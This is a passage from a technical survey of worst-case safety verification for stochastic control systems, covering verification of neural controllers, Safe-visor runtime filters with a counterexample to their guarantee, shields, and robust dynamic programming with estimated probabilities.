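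The example is favourable because it has three independent control inputs for three state variables, so the controller can push in any direction and the conditions hold for every choice of P. For a machine with 20 state variables and two motors, the designer has to find a P for which the motors can correct every deviation that the reduced model leaves out. There may be no such P with few enough dimensions for a grid.

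Finding the relation takes little computing time. The designer fixes δ, tries values of ε and of the shrinkage per step, and for each pair solves a convex optimisation problem whose number of constraints grows only linearly with the dimension. The procedure covers linear systems with one added nonlinear term whose slope stays within known limits, such as the sine above. According to Zhong and colleagues, such models describe robots with fixed joints and magnetic bearings, among other things. The recursion works for any system, but outside this class the designer has to find a relation by other means. A systematic method for general nonlinear games was still future work.

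When a system is too large for either approach, they suggest splitting it into parts, building a small abstraction of each and combining the results. Separately, the transition table can be stored in less memory.

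## Checking a trained controller against the worst adversary

A learned controller has a fixed policy, so its risk follows from the version of the recursion in which only the adversary still has a choice. If ρ(x, q) is the action that the trained controller takes in a product state outside F, then

V_(n+1)(x, q) = max over w of E_n(x, q, ρ(x, q), w).

V_H is the worst-case violation probability of this particular controller.

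Suppose training has produced a controller for the alarm system that always acts briskly, perhaps because the training rewarded speed. The recursion then gives:

| Steps left | From N | From A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.384 |
| 4 | 0.2688 | 0.4344 |

Over four steps from N, the trained controller has a worst-case risk of 0.2688, compared with 0.1548 for the best controller. Tests with an adversary that never pushes would not reveal this difference. Both controllers would break the rule with probability 0.0834, because the two actions are equally risky in N without a push and both controllers act briskly in A.

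Checking a controller takes less computation than designing one. In the drone model with 13 controller actions, checking requires computing only one thirteenth as many expected values. If the network randomises, the recursion averages over its actions, and the order of moves matters as before. Any internal memory in the network becomes part of the state, which is impractical for a memory of 64 real numbers.

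### When one cell contains several actions

For continuous states, the recursion works with cells, but a network can act differently at two points in the same cell. When the drone was 0.48 metres ahead of the vehicle and moving away at 0.2 m/s, the one-step risk was about 0.9 per cent with full braking and about 77 per cent with no reaction. If the network brakes at some points in the surrounding cell and does nothing at others, the action at the centre is not enough to bound the risk across the cell. A sound calculation has to find every action the network might take in the cell and use the one with the highest risk.

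The coupling from the previous section does not solve this problem directly, because its interface function sets the real drone's action to match the abstract drone, whereas here the network has already set that action.

If the analysis cannot rule out any action, the bound does not depend on the network. In the alarm example, the recursion would maximise over both players' actions and give 0.432, which holds for every controller. To rule out actions in a cell, the analysis needs bounds on the network's output over the whole cell. Sampling many points is not enough, because the network may act differently between them.

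### MOSAIC

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind, called MOSAIC. The network picks one of finitely many actions in each state, and a known environment responds deterministically. Randomness comes only from actuator faults, which in the experiments cause each command to be executed twice with probability 0.2.

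From a single start state, the risk is easy to compute. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps give at most 128 runs. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many start states, which MOSAIC groups into boxes, with one interval for each state variable. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each action, it adds a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere. It computes an upper and a lower bound on this output over the box. If both are negative, the network always takes the action there, and if both are positive, it never does. Otherwise MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and tries again.
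2. For each part and each possible fault, interval arithmetic gives a new box that contains every state the system could reach.
3. The same analysis starts again from the new boxes, up to the horizon. A box that touches a failure state counts as failed.

A box may still contain parts where the controller takes different actions, and the abstraction does not record which part the real state is in. MOSAIC represents the possible parts as choices in a Markov decision process and computes the maximum probability of unsafe behaviour over all choices. Bacci and Parker prove that this maximum is an upper bound for every start state in the box. The bound may be loose because the choices can combine parts that no single real run would pass through. To tighten it, MOSAIC splits the start boxes with high bounds and recomputes the branches that begin there.

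MOSAIC has no separate adversary, but adding one would not change the form of the calculation. The recursion already contains a maximum, so one player could choose both the part of the box and the action w. An automaton could be added too, if the boxes were also split wherever the label changes. Both additions would increase the number of boxes.

The experiments used a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a moving cart with four. Each network had three layers of 64 neurons. Over seven steps, the pendulum's abstraction grew to about 160,000 states, and to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart's reached about 75,000. The computations took roughly 50 and 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's start region, the bound was zero. This means that no combination of stuck commands over the seven steps leads to a failure, even though at least one command sticks in 79 per cent of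 runs.

However, seven steps is a very short horizon. The method also relies on each state having finitely many possible successors, but the drone's normally distributed noise gives each state infinitely many.

### Randomised policies and tighter abstractions

Many training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability. These probabilities change continuously with the state, so splitting a cell cannot make them constant. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore computes lower and upper bounds on each action's probability within a cell. The abstraction becomes an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities.

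In the alarm example, suppose a network in N acts briskly with probability between 0.2 and 0.5. If the adversary pushes, the probability of moving to A is between 0.24 and 0.30. The recursion uses 0.30 because A is the more dangerous state.

To find the bounds, Bacci and Parker write the network as a mixed-integer linear program. A variable equal to 0 or 1 represents whether each neuron is off or on, and the solver finds the highest and lowest score each action can receive in the cell. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all others are at their minimum. The published formula uses one minus the minimum for the other scores, which looks like a misprint. For two actions whose scores are both exactly 0, it would give an upper bound of 0.27, although each has a probability of 0.5.

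If the range for some action is too wide, the method splits the cell. In a test with a car that must not run into the car ahead, the resulting bounds differed widely. They all apply to the same task over seven steps:

| Shape of the cells | Widest permitted range | Cells inside earlier ones merged | Upper bound on risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
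| octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |

Each bound is valid, so the risk is at most 3.1 per cent, and most of the 62 per cent in the first row is approximation error. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a controller is dangerous. In this test the car ahead kept a constant speed, so the result does not cover a driver who brakes.

The bound was 5.7 per cent for a pendulum over six steps. With octagons, it was zero for a ball that the controller has to keep bouncing for 20 steps. These were typically the longest horizons the program could handle in three hours.

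If the system has finitely many states, one can query the network in each state without grouping states into cells. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks individual randomised policies on such models.

For continuous systems, later work has tightened the abstraction. Suppose two dangerous cells can each be reached with probability up to 0.1, but the sum of the two probabilities never exceeds 0.1. An interval model that treats the cells separately allows a total of 0.2. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) adds a second layer of intervals for groups of cells, which would cap the total at 0.1.

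*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines interval models with parity automata, which express rules about infinite runs. It builds the intervals from sampled trajectories. For linear systems, it shows that with enough samples every transition probability is either exactly zero or has an interval that excludes zero. The distinction matters because even a very unlikely transition can eventually happen in an infinite run.

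The size of the network is a harder limit. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that compute all reachable states work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, and their results become more pessimistic as the network grows. The paper studies planners with millions of neurons, which it describes as intractable to verify directly. Its method instead uses a small, verified controller to track the paths that the planner generates.

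*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes stepwise from multi-step verification. Checking individual steps is easier but proves less, because a network may choose a permitted action in every state and still steer the system to a point where it can no longer avoid a violation.

### Repairing a controller that fails the check

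A controller may choose the wrong action many steps before the violation that results. For example, a car that hits an obstacle despite full braking was already going too fast. Retraining can remove the fault but may introduce new ones elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed check to find which actions to change.

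Their procedure, ReachECO, follows boxes of reachable states forwards until one leads to a violation. It then looks for another action in that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step at a time, looking for an action that leaves a safe continuation from every box that can follow. The search alternates between "some action" and "every successor", like the min-max recursion, but it only records whether safety is possible and computes no probabilities.

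Changes that repair different failures can conflict, because the controller must take one action in each cell. A constraint solver therefore searches for a single controller that meets all the requirements and stays close to the original. ReachECO uses controllers with quantised inputs, which take the same action throughout each cell.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the procedure returns as repaired is safe in the model over the checked horizon, which may be infinite. They also prove that the procedure stops if the cells, actions and horizon are finite and the solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. If the procedure tries every action, it finds a repair whenever the abstraction allows one. In practice the search is less thorough, so it may stop without an answer even when a safe controller exists.

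In a task where a car follows another at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for an unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the states from which a collision is unavoidable were known in advance, verification and repair took about two seconds and changed about 8 per cent of the controller's behaviour. Retraining on the failures took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent. Without this knowledge, ReachECO took 19 seconds, using full braking as the only alternative action.

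In a second car task, the original controller had no violation in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated runs almost never visited several of these cells, so the violation may have been a rare event or an artifact of the approximation.

These results give no risk figure, because the dynamics are deterministic. If the drone's noise were cut off at five standard deviations and the noise below that treated as part of the adversary, the probability of exceeding the cut-off over 600 steps would be at most 0.07 per cent, but no controller would pass. Noise just below the cut-off can push the drone as much as an acceleration of 2.25 m/s² would. Together with the vehicle's 0.6 m/s², this exceeds the 2.5 m/s² the drone can produce. The probabilistic recursion avoids this problem because it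 accounts for the fact that such gusts hardly ever follow one another in the same direction.

### Testing against an optimising attacker

When a controller is too large to verify, a designer can search for a damaging adversary or train one. Smolka, Tiwari and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking the V*, searched for one against a controller for seven simulated birds flying in a V-formation. The attacker displaces some of the birds for 20 steps, and the controller then has 20 more steps to restore the formation. The controller plans several steps ahead but assumes no interference. One attacker displaces birds at random, and the other looks for the most harmful displacement by planning ahead in the same way as the controller. The table gives the controller's success rate over 2,000 runs.

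| Largest displacement | Random attacker | Optimising attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 0.75 | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| 1.00 | 92.3% | 20.0% |

With the largest displacement, the optimising attacker raises the risk of failure from 7.7 to 80 per cent. The stated sampling error is 10 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, so the worst-case risk is at least about 70 per cent. It may be higher, because the attacker is optimised against a controller that does nothing rather than against the trained one.

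The risk under any one attacker is a lower bound on the worst-case risk, because a stronger attacker may exist. In the alarm example, an attacker that pushes at random half the time produces a risk of 0.187 for the always-brisk controller, while the true worst case is 0.2688. The recursion approaches 0.2688 from above, so its values are upper bounds. If a designer accepts a risk of up to 15 per cent, the attacker's result is enough to reject the controller. A result of 10 per cent would not be enough to approve it, because approval requires an upper bound within the accepted risk.

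The two methods can also be combined. If a coarse abstraction gives an upper bound of 0.432 and an attacker achieves 0.187, the true value lies between them, and the gap limits how much a finer abstraction or a better attacker might still change either bound.

Attacks can also improve training. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) search for states that violate a robustness condition and train the controller on them. They leave the proof to a separate verifier. For comparison, they also derived a method based on linear matrix inequalities, and the verifier certified regions up to 78 times larger than that method did. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) also covers such certificates, which replace the recursion with a function that satisfies certain inequalities.

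Statistical verification tests a controller under randomly sampled conditions instead of searching for the worst case. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) samples start states and disturbances and gives guarantees for a finite horizon. Because the disturbances are random, these guarantees do not cover an adversary who chooses them deliberately.

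### Learning in the product game without a model

All the upper bounds above need a model of the system. Without one, both players can learn by playing the product game. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, for turn-based games with a rule about infinite runs. The rule is represented by a deterministic parity automaton, whose numbers are called colours. In their convention, a run satisfies the rule when the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd rather than even.

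Learning algorithms need rewards, so the method translates colours into rewards. With κ colours, numbered from 0 to κ − 1, and a small positive number ε, a state of colour c has

reward ε^(κ − c) if c is odd, and 0 if c is even;

discount factor 1 − ε^(κ − c).

The discount factor reduces all later rewards. For example, suppose the rule is that alarms must eventually stop, N has colour 1, A has colour 2, κ = 3 and ε = 0.01. A run that stays in N forever earns 0.0001 at each step, for a discounted total of exactly 1. A run that alternates between N and A forever earns only about 0.0099 in total, because each alarm reduces all later rewards by 1 per cent. A run with ten alarms followed by N forever satisfies the rule but earns about 0.90. With ε = 0.001 it would earn about 0.99, and the total approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

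Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pair of policies that depend only on the current product state, the expected total reward approaches the probability of success as ε approaches 0. A standard algorithm, minimax-Q, then learns both policies. It keeps an estimate for every state-action pair, and after each move it shifts the estimate for the pair just used towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. That value is the highest estimate in the next state on the controller's turn and the lowest on the adversary's.

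Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that, for every sufficiently small ε, this process converges to a controller with the highest guaranteed probability of success. The proof requires finitely many states and suitable conditions on exploration and the learning rate. It does not show how to calculate how small ε must be without knowing the game, or bound the risk after a finite number of samples. They note that a method with such a guarantee could be arbitrarily slow if some transitions are very unlikely. After a million steps, the learned values may be too high or too low.

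A small ε also slows learning. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, the discount factor for colour 0 is 1 − 10^(−14), so even very distant rewards count almost fully. The researchers therefore start with one colour and add others only if the run keeps visiting states that need them.

In the grid experiments, a robot has to reach certain areas repeatedly and avoid a danger zone while an adversary pushes it sideways. On one small grid, the version with gradually added colours learned an optimal controller. An earlier method by Hahn and colleagues, which gave a reward with a probability of only one in a hundred million, had not converged after a billion steps. On a ten-by-ten grid, where the best guaranteed probability of success is 0.9, the version with gradually added colours came close to this from the hardest starting cell. With all colours present from the start, the controller reached only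 about 0.5.

To measure these success rates, the researchers gave the full model to PRISM, which computed the strongest adversary for each learned controller. The guarantees on the grids therefore come from a calculation with a known model. This calculation wasn't feasible for continuous versions of the tasks or for a robot arm, so the researchers wrote the adversary by hand and estimated success from 1,000 runs of 100 steps. These runs would miss a stronger adversary, if one exists. The robot arm learned to perform its first task almost as well as possible against an adversary that could move an obstacle into its way with a probability of 10 per cent.

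## Filtering the actions of an unverified controller

An engineer can use a controller that is too large to verify, as long as a filter checks every action before it reaches the motors. The filter uses only the proposed action and the current state, so the controller can be a neural network, purchased software or a human operator. If the filter blocks an action, a verified fallback controller acts instead.

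The cost-to-go values already contain what such a filter needs. Suppose the product game is in state s with n + 1 steps left, and the controller proposes the action u. If the system takes u now and the fallback controller plays the min-max policy from then on, the worst-case probability of a violation is

max over w of E_n(s, u, w).

The designer sets a risk budget η, the largest acceptable probability of violation over the whole horizon. The simplest filter accepts u if the number above is at most η.

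In the alarm example, if the controller proposes brisk in N with four steps left and the adversary pushes, the next state is A with probability 0.4 and N with probability 0.6, so the risk is 0.4 × 0.342 + 0.6 × 0.108 = 0.2016. A filter with budget η = 0.21 accepts the proposal, and one with η = 0.20 blocks it. The budget cannot be lower than 0.1548, because the fallback controller alone carries that risk.

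### Why the test fails when repeated

Suppose η is 0.21 and the controller proposes the brisk action at every step. In N, the computed risk is 0.2016 with four steps left, 0.156 with three, 0.12 with two and 0 with one, so every proposal passes. In A, the filter blocks every proposal, since even the best action there carries a risk of at least 0.3. But the fallback controller also takes the brisk action in A. The filtered system therefore always takes the brisk action, and its worst-case risk is 0.2688.

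Each test assumes that the proposed action is the last departure from the fallback policy. To see how the departures add up, define the extra risk of an action as

max over w of E_n(s, u, w) − V_(n+1)(s).

The brisk action in N adds 0.0468 to the risk with four steps left, 0.048 with three and 0.06 with two. If the adversary always pushes, the system is in N at these times with probability 1, 0.6 and 0.64. The expected total is 0.0468 + 0.6 × 0.048 + 0.64 × 0.06 = 0.114, which is the difference between 0.2688 and the fallback controller's 0.1548. A sound filter has to track the risk that earlier decisions have added.

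### The Safe-visor architecture

In 2019, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo proposed Safe-visor, a filter with a fallback controller. They borrowed the idea of a sandbox from computer security, where untrusted software may act on the rest of a machine only through a guarded interface. They call the filter the supervisor and the fallback controller the safety advisor.

The older Simplex architecture (2001) also switches between an unverified and a verified controller, but it is designed for deterministic systems that have to stay within a fixed set. Both Simplex controllers perform the same task, though not equally well. The Safe-visor fallback controller only keeps the system safe, so the unverified controller has to perform the task.

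The 2019 version handled noise, but it could only enforce rules of the form "stay in this set". It also ignored the error from dividing the state space into cells, so only experiments could support its guarantee. *Safe-Visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) removed both limits by expressing the rule as an automaton and accounting for the error with the (ε, δ) relation described earlier. The systems it covers have no adversary. Zhong and colleagues added one in 2022 and applied the same construction to neural networks in 2023. The 2023 paper uses η for the required probability of safety, so its η of 0.99 corresponds to a risk budget of 0.01.

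The 2021 paper also explains why the filter cannot compute the true risk of the combined system. That risk depends on what the unverified controller will propose later, which is unknown, and on what it would have proposed in states that the run could have reached but did not. The filter receives only one proposal per step, for the current state, so Zhong and colleagues estimate the risk from the history of the run.

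### The acceptance test

Before the mission, a computer builds the finite abstraction and computes the fallback policy and the values V_n with the corrected recursion. During the mission, the filter of Zhong and colleagues tracks the real state, the abstract state x̂ and the automaton state q. When the controller proposes an action u after k steps, the filter makes two checks.

The filter first searches for an abstract action û that matches u. After the real system takes u and the abstract one takes û, the two systems must still be close with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does. If no such û exists, the filter blocks u, because the values V_n would no longer apply to the real system.

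The filter then accepts u if

1 − C1 · C2 ≤ η.

Here C1 describes the past. It is a product with one factor for each step taken so far,

(1 − δ) · min over ŵ of P(the abstract system's next state rules out a violation),

where the probability uses the abstract state and action of that step. C2 describes the future:

C2 = (1 − δ) · (1 − max over ŵ of Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û, ŵ) · V_(H−k−1)(x̂′, q̄(x̂′, q))).

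If several abstract actions match u, the filter uses the one with the highest estimated risk. After accepting a proposal, it updates the abstract state with û; after blocking one, it uses the fallback controller's action.

The test needs little computation, because C1 gains only one factor per step. The work per decision grows with the number of abstract states, adversary actions and matching actions. The filter must store the values V_n for every n, whereas the recursion alone needs only the latest. For the drone's stricter rule, with 2,001 abstract states, 4 automaton states and 600 steps, the filter stores about 4.8 million numbers.

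δ sets a minimum on the computed risk, and the same minimum applies to the filter's estimate. With η = 0.01 and 600 steps, the filter blocks every proposal from the start unless δ is at most about 17 in a million.

### A counterexample to the guarantee

The alarm example contradicts a theorem in which Zhong and colleagues state that a system with this filter breaks its rule with probability at most η, whatever the unverified controller proposes and however the adversary plays.

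This example again uses η = 0.21, with ε = δ = 0 because the game is already finite. A step from N cannot complete two alarms in a row, so it contributes a factor of 1 to C1. As long as the run stays in N, C1 remains 1 and the test is the same as the simple one, which accepts every brisk proposal. Once the system has passed through A, C1 falls to 0.7 and the filter blocks everything from then on. If the adversary always pushes, the total risk is 0.252, which is below the simple test's 0.2688 but still above the budget.

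C1 counts only the chance that a past step broke the rule at once, not the chance that it led to a more dangerous state. With a long horizon the gap can be very large. Suppose a vehicle can drive slowly without risk or take corners fast. A fast corner causes a skid with probability 1 per cent, and a skidding vehicle crashes one step later. No corner causes a crash within the same step, so C1 stays at 1 and a filter with η = 0.01 accepts fast cornering every time. Over 600 steps the probability of a crash is about 99.8 per cent.

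The published proof assumes the inequality 1 − C1 · C2 ≤ η for every possible history. The filter enforces this only when it accepts a proposal. When it blocks one, as in A or during the skid, the fallback controller acts even if the estimate is far above η. The 2021 and 2023 versions use the same kind of test, so the example applies to them too, though for the 2021 version the adversary's push must be treated as a fixed part of the system.

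### A budget that runs down

A small change to the filter keeps the total within η. The filter starts with an allowance of η − V_H(s_0), the part of the budget that the fallback controller does not use. It accepts a proposal if the proposal's extra risk is at most the remaining allowance, then subtracts that extra risk from the allowance. The fallback controller's action has no extra risk, so it is always available.

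The filter works because the expected sum of the remaining allowance b and the value V_n(s) of the current state never rises. The sum starts at η. If the system takes an action with extra risk r, the expected value of the next state is at most V_(n+1)(s) + r, by the definition of extra risk, and the allowance falls to b − r. At the end, V_0 is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and the allowance is not negative, so the probability of a violation is at most η. The argument holds for any controller and any adversary, with or without memory. It also holds for the corrected recursion if the filter still checks that a matching û exists.

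In the alarm example with η = 0.21, the allowance is 0.0552. The first brisk move uses 0.0468 of it and leaves 0.0084. That is too little for a second brisk move with three steps left, which would use 0.048. The total risk is 0.2016. In the cornering example, the filter allows one fast corner in the whole run.

This filter can be stricter than necessary. With η = 0.24, it still blocks the second brisk move because only 0.0384 of the allowance remains after the first. Yet two brisk moves followed by the fallback policy carry a total risk of only 0.2304. The second move happens only if the first leads back to N, which has probability 0.6 when the adversary pushes. The filter could therefore reserve the whole remaining allowance for that case and raise it to 0.0384/0.6 = 0.064, which is enough to allow the second move. It has to check this allocation against every adversary action. If the adversary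 holds back, the total risk is 0.1 × 0.342 + 0.9 × (0.108 + 0.064) = 0.189, which is also below η.

Such a filter could let through any controller whose worst-case risk is at most η, provided it divides the allowance correctly at each step. Finding the right division requires knowing how much risk the controller will take from each possible next state, and an unverified network does not come with this information.

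### Experiments on a motor and a drone

The published experiments use the test with C1 and C2. In one, Zhong and colleagues simulated an electric motor controlled by a neural network for seven minutes, or 21,000 steps. The motor started at 6.28 radians per second, and for that starting speed the rule required it to stay between about 5.50 and 7.07, with the current also within limits. The network had learned to follow a target speed, which the researchers set to 5.59, close to the lower limit, for 2,500 steps. Every run broke the rule without the filter, but none of 100,000 runs did with the filter and η = 0.001, and the network still supplied 84.73 per cent of the actions.

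This example has no adversary, so the runs are direct evidence of how likely a violation is. With 95 per cent confidence, the probability is below about 0.003 per cent, well within the budget. This result holds only for this network and this sequence of targets.

The drone experiments used the plain limit on one axis and the stricter rule on the other, with a risk budget of 1 per cent over one minute. The neural network received the positions and velocities of the drone and the vehicle and chose target values for a simple position controller. The table lists the plain limit first.

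| Experiment | Proposals accepted | Rule kept with filter | Rule kept without filter | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random controller | 70.51%, 70.03% | 100% | 0% | 2.4 ms, 2.4 ms |
| Simulation, neural controller | 92.75%, 92.40% | 100% | 100% | 3.1 ms, 3.3 ms |
| Physical drone, neural controller | 2.50%, 8.00% | 100% | 0% | 4.2 ms, 3.4 ms |

The results for the random controller come from 100,000 simulated runs in the 2022 paper, and the simulated results for the neural controller come from 10,000 runs in the 2023 paper. Both papers include the physical results. The 2022 table leaves the physical drone's success rates blank, which suggests that the 100 and 0 per cent in the 2023 table are based on very few flights.

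Each decision took a small part of the 100 milliseconds between steps. The preparation took about 1.2 hours for the plain limit and 5.2 hours for the stricter rule, without parallel computation.

In the experiments with the neural controller, the vehicle followed a clover-shaped path. This path tests the worst case no better than the random driving in the 2022 simulations. The counterexample above shows that the theorem cannot guarantee a total risk below 1 per cent against a hostile driver, and the runs cannot guarantee it either.

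The abstraction used δ = 0 and ε = 0.0674 metres, so the filter in effect works with a limit of about 0.43 metres instead of 0.5. In both papers, the abstract drone's planned acceleration is limited to 0.12 m/s², which is probably a misprint for 1.2. With the published matrices, the corrections that keep the two drones together need at most 1.29 m/s² of the available 2.5, which leaves 1.21 for the plan. A plan limited to 0.12 also could not keep up with a vehicle that accelerates at 0.6.

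The same matrices show how far a proposal may differ from a planned action and still pass the first check. When the real and abstract drones are in the same state, the limit is about 1.76 m/s², which allows every acceleration the drone can produce. Once their states differ, the filter accepts only proposals that keep the difference within what the relation allows.

### Sets of permitted actions

A filter can also work without any record of the past if the designer fixes the permitted actions for each state and time in advance. Filters of this type are often called shields, or probabilistic shields if they allow some risk. The recursion can check a whole shield at once by taking the maximum over both players:

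V_(n+1)(s) = max over permitted u of max over w of E_n(s, u, w).

The result covers every controller that stays within the permitted sets, however it chooses among them.

For the alarm example, the next table shows the worst-case risk from N over four steps if the shield permits the brisk action in N only at certain times. In A, the shield permits only the brisk action, which is the fallback there.

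| Steps left when brisk is permitted in N | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2016 |
| 3 | 0.1932 |
| 2 | 0.2016 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.2304 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.2472 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.2304 |
| 4, 3 and 2 | 0.2688 |

With one step left, the brisk action in N is harmless and can always be permitted.

With η = 0.21, the shield can permit the brisk action at any one of the three times, but not at two. Because no shield contains all the others, the designer has to decide beforehand when speed is most useful. A filter that keeps a record can leave this choice to the controller.

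A designer might instead permit every action whose risk is below some threshold when the fallback policy is used afterwards. Setting the threshold equal to η repeats the mistake of the simple test. In the alarm example, a threshold of 0.21 gives a total risk of 0.2688, and a threshold of 0.20 gives 0.2304. At 0.15, the shield permits the brisk action only when two or fewer steps remain, and the total risk of 0.2016 is within the budget. The designer can therefore use a threshold to construct the sets of permitted actions, but still has to check them with the recursion.

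### Filters that allow no risk

These complications disappear if the rule must never be broken. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) studies this case for computer networks under attack, using a game in which the defender and the attacker take turns and nothing is random.

The computation starts with the set of states in which the rule is already broken and works backwards. It adds an attacker's state if at least one move from it leads into the set, and a defender's state if every move from it does. When it can add no more states, the set contains exactly the states from which the attacker can force a violation. The shield permits every defender action that leads outside this set.

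Such a shield allows every policy that never breaks the rule under any permitted attack. It blocks an action only if the attacker could then force a violation, so no safe policy can use that action. After any action it allows, the defender can still stay safe, so the action adds no risk that must be accounted for later. A largest shield therefore exists when the permitted risk is zero, but may not exist when it is positive.

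The network of Hsain and Almuhammadi has five machines, each of which can be clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed. The database and its backup must never both be compromised, detected or destroyed, and at least three machines must remain in operation. The game has 150,000 states when the automata are included.

A second automaton limits how much the attacker may destroy, and the computation has to remove the moves that exceed this limit. If it treated them as violations of the safety rule instead, the attacker could win just by exceeding its own limit. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that limiting the attacker never reduces the number of states from which the defender is safe.

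Random noise makes a zero-risk filter much harder to use. In the alarm example, when two or more steps are left, every action from N leaves two alarms in a row possible, so the filter would permit nothing. The drone has the same problem, and cutting off its noise at five standard deviations does not help, for the reason given in the previous section.

### What safety costs in performance

In simulation, the neural controller kept the drone within its limits in all 10,000 runs without the filter, but the filter, when added, blocked more than 7 per cent of its actions. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the vehicle may behave as badly as possible. A filter that protects against sudden braking has to block some actions that would be harmless behind a vehicle that never brakes.

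On the physical drone, the fallback controller supplied 97.5 per cent of the actions on one axis and 92 per cent on the other. The filtered drone followed the rules, but this is little evidence about the network's own behaviour, because the network rarely had control. Since the fallback controller only minimises risk, a mission that requires more than staying near the vehicle could stop making progress under such a filter.

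The designer can give the unverified controller more freedom by raising η. In the alarm example, η = 0.1548 allows no brisk move from N before the last step, 0.2016 allows one at the start, and 0.2688 allows all of them. A finer abstraction can also help, but it slows decisions. For the motor, increasing the number of abstract states from 101 to 3,601 reduced ε from 0.50 to 0.076 and lowered the bound on the fallback controller's risk, but it also raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds.

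The acceptance rate depends on what the controller proposes. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation with two cars and η = 0.1, the filter accepted 27.27 per cent of the actions of a controller that chose at random. Hsain and Almuhammadi describe the filter itself by calculating the average share of the defender's actions that the shield permits, over all states the game can reach. Neither figure measures how well the system does its job. In two of Hsain and Almuhammadi's networks, the shields guaranteed the safety rule and the structural measures were nearly the same, but when both sides learned to play within the shield, on average 22.7 per cent of the machines stayed clean in one network and 80.7 per cent in the other.

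A filter also depends on its model at every step. In the earlier case, a push during cautious operation in N leads to an alarm with probability 0.3, but the model uses 0.2. A filter with η = 0.21 would then accept a brisk first move because the computed risk is 0.2016, although the true risk is 0.237. Filters computed from logged data have to allow for such errors in the probabilities.

The Safe-visor filter also needs accurate measurements. It uses the full state of the system and the adversary's last action. On the test-bed, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and velocity. The researchers measured the noise for the filter's model on the physical drone but trained the network in a simulation without noise or disturbances.

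## Bounds when the transition probabilities are estimated from data

Every bound so far takes the transition probabilities as given, but in practice engineers have to estimate them, usually by counting outcomes in logged runs. The vehicle from the previous section skids on a fast corner with a probability of 1 per cent, so a log of 200 fast corners has a 13 per cent chance of containing no skids. An engineer who treats the frequencies in such a log as exact computes a crash risk of zero for any horizon, although a vehicle that always corners fast is almost certain to crash within 600 steps.

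Minimising the estimated risk makes such errors worse. If ten actions each carry a risk of 5 per cent and the log contains 20 trials of each, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one action shows no failures, and the recursion will pick such an action. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) reported that the practice at the time was to ignore such errors, even though the best policy is quite sensitive to them.

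### Letting the adversary pick the probabilities

Robust dynamic programming replaces each estimated distribution with a confidence set, which contains every distribution that the data do not rule out at a chosen confidence. Call each combination (x, u, w) of a state and the two players' actions a row, and let C(x, u, w) be its confidence set. Outside F, the recursion becomes

V_(n+1)(x, q) = min over u of max over w of max over p in C(x, u, w) of Σ p(x′) · V_n(x′, τ(q, L(x′))).

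We can merge the two maxima by treating the pair (w, p) as a single action of the adversary. The earlier proof then applies unchanged if a worst pair exists, which it does when the sets are closed and the players have finitely many actions. If every confidence set contains the true distribution of its row, the true system is one of the adversary's options, so V_H is at least the true worst-case risk.

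The log must also record the adversary's actions. Otherwise the frequencies only describe its behaviour during data collection, and the bound may not hold if the adversary behaves differently.

In Iyengar's experiments, each iteration of the robust recursion took about twice as long as an ordinary one. He also compared the robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which a player decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exact, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case consistent with the data.

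### Independence between rows

The recursion lets the adversary choose p separately in each row and again at each visit. This condition is called rectangularity because the set of permitted transition tables is a product of the sets for the individual rows, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

Iyengar discusses an urn example in which the condition does not fit. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The probability of red is exactly 1/3. But in the recursion, the adversary can assume at the first step that there are no green balls, so the drawn ball is not green. At the second step it can assume that there are no blue balls, so a ball that is not green must be red. If red stands for a violation, the computed upper bound is 1, which is valid but uninformative.

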